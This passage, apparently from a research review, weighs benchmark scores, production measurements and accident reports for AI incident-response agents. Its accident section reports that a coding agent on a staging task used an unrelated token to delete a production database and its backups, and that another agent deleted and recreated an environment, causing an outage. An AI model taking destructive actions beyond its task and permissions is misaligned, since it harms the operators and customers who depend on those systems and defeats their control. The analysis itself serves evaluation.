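The calculation also assumes that the test detects every harm, but a check of the application alone might miss a deleted backup. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with this problem for model judges by measuring how often a judge misses real failures and how often it flags good answers. If a check caught only 70% of harmful actions and raised no false alarms, 90 apparently clean runs would be consistent with a harm rate as high as 4.7%, instead of 3.3%.

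Published safety measures may also use a different unit from the break-even formula, which needs a rate per incident. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues calculate "intervention risk", the share of an agent's actions that reach beyond the affected part of the system or break a safety rule. If 1% of actions broke a rule and an agent took five independent actions per incident, about 4.9% of incidents would include a violation. But many violations do no damage, and a permitted action can still cause an outage, so the converted figure is only a rough guide to h.

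A company could collect more trials by having engineers approve every action and recording the harmful ones they stop. At one incident a day, 900 trials would take about two and a half years. The company would probably change the model or harness in that time, which would make the earlier trials weaker evidence about the new agent.

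## Evidence from production: operators' measurements and accident reports

The break-even calculation used assumed values for how long engineers take and how often an agent does harm. A company that uses an agent can measure both, but few published systems can carry out repairs. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 operations systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised engineers, six chose their own queries but could not make changes, and two could carry out repairs. Those two are Stratus, which its developers tested on benchmarks, and Nissist, which 20 on-call engineers tried on five incidents.

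Four other accounts describe agents that companies use. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents in Meta's recommendation and ranking systems. *KRCA* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) covers agents that repair a large cloud network, and *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) covers an assistant for one software team at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

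| Agent | Scale | What it may do | Who judged its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diviner, Meta | Several thousand incidents, including several hundred severe ones | Investigate and advise | A model judge, using outcomes that engineers had reviewed |
| KRCA, Kuaishou | More than 2,000 alerts a day | Investigate and report | The engineers responsible for the affected services |
| Network agents, cloud provider | A network with about 3,000 incidents a day | Repair approved types of incident without asking | Automatic health checks after each repair |
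| Runbook assistant, AWS | 232 incidents in 17 weeks | Comment on tickets and suggest edits to written procedures | Nobody scored its accuracy |

### How often the diagnosis was right

Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored incidents. In 60%, it gave a "useful direction", meaning it correctly narrowed the search to a subsystem or a kind of failure. Two experts graded a sample of investigations without seeing the model judge's scores, and the team used the differences between the experts' grades and the judge's to revise the judge's instructions. The scores leave out incidents without a reliable record of the cause. If those incidents were harder for the agent, its accuracy across all incidents is lower.

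Diviner's accuracy at Meta depended heavily on the kind of failure. It found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network incidents but only 25% of those caused by experiment rollouts. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues explain that the agent often lacked the evidence it needed, such as a record of when each experiment had started and whom it affected, and a better model would not supply that record.

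KRCA named both the right service and the right type of failure in 82% of 483 incidents. KRCA and Diviner were measured on different tasks and incidents, so this figure doesn't show that KRCA is the better agent. KRCA has to name only a type of failure, whereas Diviner has to explain the specific mechanism. KRCA's figure also covers incidents that usually show up in metrics, such as traffic surges, overloaded processors and slow databases, while Diviner's incidents include faulty code and badly published models.

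The engineers who judged KRCA may also have been influenced by it, because they received its report during the incident and wrote their own account of the cause afterwards. An account from an engineer who had not seen the report would have been more independent.

KRCA was wrong mostly when services did not record the metrics it needed, which made it stop searching too early, or when several services failed at once and it could not separate the original fault from the rest. Many benchmarks avoid both problems by recording full telemetry and injecting one fault at a time.

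### What engineers thought of the agents

Five experienced engineers at Kuaishou each rated the usefulness of 30 of KRCA's reports. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, and about 79% of the ratings were 4 or higher. These ratings show that the engineers found the reports helpful, but not that the reports were correct.

Opinions of an assistant can also improve without any visible change in the work. At AWS, engineers praised the assistant after the first eight weeks and wanted to keep it after the second phase, but alarm tickets stayed open slightly longer during that phase (about 4.7 days on average, compared with 4.2).

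*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes more mixed views from six practitioners at Westermo, a maker of network equipment, who assessed agents' reports on two real test failures. Most aspects of the reports received both the highest and the lowest possible rating. The practitioners valued the log lines that the agents picked out, but warned that a plausible wrong conclusion could still influence an investigation after people had set the report aside. One said that if an agent describes a log as normal, "you might not even think about looking there". The agents were not yet part of Westermo's routine work, so these are opinions about possible use.

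### How much time the agents saved

Kuaishou took an average of about 52 minutes to locate a root cause between 2024 and October 2025, and 11.8 minutes in the six months after it introduced the KRCA agent. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in one incident the agent cut diagnosis from the usual 30 minutes to 5, saving more than $130,000 in sales at $5,200 a minute.

At Meta, incidents in which Diviner assisted took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, with a 95% interval of 46% to 58%. Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%. The reduction in time was about 52% in groups whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for the agent, but between 0% and 10% in groups without such procedures.

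Neither company assigned agents to incidents at random, so other differences between the incidents may account for part of the saving. Meta counts an incident as assisted if its records show that someone or something started Diviner, and engineers may have used it more for certain kinds of incident. Teams that wrote procedures may also have had better monitoring or more staff, and writing the procedures could itself have helped their engineers. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues acknowledge such differences and do not claim that Diviner caused the whole reduction.

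The size of the reduction is another reason for caution. If Diviner saved time only in the 60% of incidents where it gave a useful direction, and all incidents would otherwise have taken equally long, it would have had to cut the time for those incidents by 87% (0.52/0.60) to lower the average by 52%. So large a cut seems unlikely, because time to mitigation also includes coordination and recovery, which a diagnosis shortens only indirectly. The agent may have helped in other incidents by ruling out causes, but selection probably explains some of the difference.

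#### A baseline that moves

Changes in incidents, staff and software can also affect before-and-after comparisons. Kuaishou's engineers, for example, could have improved their monitoring during the same months, and the later incidents could have been easier.

The AWS study shows how much resolution times can vary even when an agent is in use throughout. Its assistant reads each new ticket, searches the team's written procedures and logs, and posts an assessment after a median of 36 seconds. The average time to resolve an alarm ticket was 12.9 days in the third week and 0.7 days in the eighth. Comparing only those two weeks would show a 95% reduction, but in the second phase the average rose from about 1 day in the sixth week to 8.8 days in the seventh.

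D'Antonio and Xie had no comparison group and recognise that resolution time depends on many outside factors. In hindsight, they would have measured time to diagnosis, which the ticketing system did not record. That measure is closer to what the assistant does, but it would still have needed a comparison.

#### Sharing the work with engineers

When an agent only advises, the result also depends on the engineer. A good engineer can catch a wrong diagnosis before it does harm, so the low accident rate of an advisory system is weak evidence of what would happen if the agent acted alone. An engineer can also ignore a correct diagnosis, or find the cause before the agent does.

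Diviner takes a median of about 15 minutes to reach a conclusion. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues found that experienced engineers could be faster on familiar failures, which made even a correct answer from the agent of little use. They therefore had the agent start investigating from earlier, more sensitive alerts, before symptoms were serious enough to open an incident. In matched cases, this made its findings available about half an hour earlier. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would show no improvement from this change.

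### Repairs without an engineer

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes agents that have much more authority. One agent classifies an incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result. Before each repair, the system estimates which services and customers would suffer if the action failed and whether the network has enough spare equipment. If the risk is too high, it passes the incident to an engineer. It also saves the previous configuration and restores it if the health checks fail.

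The company let the agents repair some types of incident without approval only after they had performed well as advisers. It started with 12 types and reached 47 after six months. If the agents fail too often on one type, they automatically lose some of their authority over it.

Malik reports that the agents resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without human help. The average resolution took 5 minutes, compared with 10.2 hours for common types of incident at the start of the project. The 10.2 hours probably include time spent waiting for an engineer, so the 122-fold difference likely overstates how much faster an agent works than a person.

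The success rate covers only the types of incident that the company had approved for the agents. If these made up 30% of all incidents, for example, the agents would resolve 29% of the total. The approved types are also the ones the company understands best. An agent might do much worse on the other types, which is why the company keeps engineers to handle them.

The agents made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these affected customers. No autonomous action caused an incident in the two most serious categories. A record like this could be much stronger evidence about harm than a benchmark, because it can cover many more repairs. If the agents handled a tenth of the network's 3,000 daily incidents for six months, they would have dealt with about 54,000. By the 3/n rule, no serious accidents over that many independent incidents would put the accident rate below about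 1 in 18,000, compared with 1 in 30 for a clean run of SREGym.

That limit would apply to the whole system, including its approved list, risk checks and automatic reversal. One could not expect the same record from the same model with broader access. The calculation also assumes that the company traced every serious accident to its cause, and it leaves out less serious harm.

### Vendors' tests on their own incidents

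Companies that sell agents have also begun to test them on real incidents. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, collected past incidents from hundreds of its own teams to test its agent, Bits AI SRE. Shan and Ratchford explain in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* that engineers recorded the correct cause of each incident, and the agent then investigated the archived telemetry. A model judge, which the company had adjusted to match human graders, decided whether the agent was right.

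Datadog tested its own product on its own past incidents. These incidents are more realistic than injected faults, and repeating the test can show whether a new version is better than the last. But Datadog knows its systems unusually well and presumably monitors them thoroughly with its own tools, so a customer with patchy telemetry might see worse results.

One of Datadog's examples also shows how much a test's result depends on the answer recorded as correct. Some pods kept crashing, and an early version of the agent reported that one had run out of memory. A later version found that unusually large messages had filled the memory. Both answers are true, but only the second would help an engineer prevent more crashes. A test that accepted the first would not have measured the improvement.

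Shan and Ratchford say the agent reduces customers' resolution times by "up to 95%". AWS says customers who tried its DevOps Agent before the general release reported up to 75% shorter resolution times and a root-cause accuracy of 94%. "Up to" describes the best result, and a single good week can produce a large reduction, as in the AWS ticket figures. The 94% is also hard to compare with Diviner's 45%, because customers who report their own results may count a helpful answer as a correct one.

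### The missing controlled trial

A convincing test would randomly assign incidents to engineers with and without an agent, then compare recovery times and any damage. No such trial appears to have been published for an operations agent that uses a language model. Zhao and colleagues give their highest grade of evidence only to controlled comparisons in production that measure both recovery and harm, and none of the 22 systems they audited earned it. Narya, an older system without a language model, was the only one in their wider review that did. It predicts failures and takes a limited set of preventive actions to protect virtual machines, and its developers measured the outcome over 15 months.

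In a controlled study, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues gave the same past incidents to Claude with its standard features and to Claude in the Diviner harness. The harness raised the score for exact diagnosis by 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 20) and halved the running time. This is good evidence that the harness improves the agent, but it does not show how much either version helps an engineer.

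Independent checks are also missing. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, classifies 1,794 studies of the reliability and scalability of cloud and related systems, and discusses four operations agents with results from production, including KRCA and XiHe. XiHe assisted in more than 3,000 incidents over a year, with 94.6% accuracy, 95.1% satisfaction and a 25.8% reduction in the time to find the cause. Balasubramanian cautions that all such reports come from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently replicated them. The same is true of the reports on Diviner, the network agents and the AWS assistant.

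Companies choose what to publish, and a team whose agent wasted engineers' time has little reason to write a paper about it, so the published results are probably better than the typical ones. Balasubramanian's review also relied on abstracts, which can blur important distinctions. For example, it counts KRCA's accuracy of 88% for services and 79% for failure types as production evidence, although both figures come from a test on past failures.

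### What accident reports add

Successful deployments provide little evidence of the worst an agent can do. Accident reports provide more, but they usually rely entirely on accounts from the people involved, who may disagree about the cause.

#### PocketOS

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Crane, the agent ran into a problem with a password or key and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

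The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. The token, which the company had created to manage web addresses, also allowed its holder to delete storage. A single request deleted the production data and the backups on the same volume. Railway confirmed the deletion and later recovered the data. Why the agent did this is less certain, because the main evidence is Crane's account and the agent's explanation afterwards.

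Cursor is a coding tool, but managing credentials and storage is operations work. A test that could reveal this failure would need a forgotten token with excessive permissions, a production system the token could reach, and a check of that system's data and backups after the run. Many benchmarks, including Incident-Arena, could not reveal it because they confine the agent. A low accident rate on them partly reflects that confinement.

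A check for damage elsewhere would help, but only if it covered the systems that were damaged. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measures how many previously healthy services get worse after a repair. When a language model acted directly, the system recovered in 64% of trials, but 25.6% of previously unaffected services deteriorated. With GuardedAct, which restricts the agent's actions and tries them in a sandbox first, the system recovered in 87.4% of trials and 5.2% of those services deteriorated. In the PocketOS case, checking only the staging services would have missed the damage, because the deleted database belonged to production.

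#### Amazon

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon had called its engineers to a meeting about a series of outages in its online shop. An internal note listed changes made with the help of generative AI as one factor. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed incorrect advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

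By Amazon's account, the agent gave advice for operations work but did not make the change. A benchmark that supplies only correct documentation could not reveal this kind of failure. It would need to include an outdated page that contradicts the live system and check whether the agent notices. It would also need to include engineers as participants and measure how often they follow the bad advice.

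In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment. Amazon confirmed an interruption to a single service in one region, but blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions rather than the AI. Both explanations can be true, because the agent could take a destructive action only if its permissions allowed it. A benchmark that tests for this failure would need a fault that the agent can easily clear by deleting the environment, and scoring that penalizes the resulting loss of service.

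Accident reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many times agents with similar access did similar work without an accident. News coverage also favours dramatic cases, so the reported accidents probably do not represent the usual harm, such as a bad setting that somebody corrects the next morning. They are more useful as a source of test cases, because each one involved a hazard at a real company.

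### Comparing test scores with production results

None of the studies described here reports the same agent's results on a public benchmark and in production, judged the same way. For example, Datadog published SREGym results for its product Scout 1.0, but Shan and Ratchford's claim about customers concerns Bits AI SRE.

The closest comparisons use companies' own past incidents. KRCA named the right service in 88% of 300 past failures and the right type in 79%, so it got both right in somewhere between 67% and 79% of them. Its 82% in production was therefore 3 to 15 points higher. A gap of three points could be due to chance.

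KRCA may have done better in production for several reasons. The 483 live incidents included some that engineers resolved before they became full failures, and these may have been easier to diagnose. For the test, the developers removed failure-related alerts from the agent's memory, whereas in production it could learn from earlier failures. Finally, different people judged the two sets of answers.

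Diviner also scored higher in production than in a replay of past incidents, with 45% versus 35% for exact causes and 60% versus 48% for useful directions. Again, the gap does not measure how well the replay predicts production performance, because the production figures are shares of incidents that passed a threshold, while the replay figures are average scores that include partial credit. The replay also used different incidents, and some of their original telemetry may no longer have been available.

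A third system may have done worse in production than in offline tests. Balasubramanian reports that DualLane was 96.5% accurate offline but had 7.1% "agent-induced errors" after more than a year of use. If both figures were shares of the same kind of task, the error rate would have roughly doubled from 3.5%. But Balasubramanian does not say in the summary what the 7.1% is a share of, so this comparison is uncertain.

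Kuaishou's tests also allow a loose comparison with a public benchmark. Jiang and colleagues ran RCA-Agent, the agent released with OpenRCA, on their 300 failures. With Claude Opus 4.6, it named the right service in 57% of cases and the right type of failure in 47%. The same model has scored 34.9% on OpenRCA, which would have understated its performance on these real failures. However, OpenRCA tasks can also require the time the fault began, the 34.9% may have come from a different harness, and at Kuaishou the agent had the company's diagnostic tools and a knowledge base of past alerts.

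For older diagnostic methods, by contrast, test systems seem to overstate accuracy in production. Balasubramanian concludes that they do, and Zhao and colleagues cite a comparison in which methods that infer causes from telemetry transferred poorly from synthetic to real systems. Those methods depend on patterns in the data that may differ on a real system. An agent that can look up a company's procedures and choose new queries might adapt better, but these studies did not test that.

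The network agents come closest to a case where an early measurement predicted later performance. When they only made recommendations, 94% of those recommendations were accurate, and they later resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents on their own. The two rates measure different things, and the list of approved incidents grew in between. Still, the advisory phase used the company's own incidents, equipment and procedures, so it was much closer to the agents' later work than a public benchmark could be.

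To find out how well benchmark scores predict production results, researchers would need to test several agents on the same benchmark and then on the same stream of a company's incidents. The agents could work in the background, with their answers hidden from the on-call engineers and scored by graders who don't know which agent produced them. Testing a single agent would show only whether its score was too high or too low, while testing a dozen would let researchers see whether the agents that led the benchmark also did best on the company's incidents.
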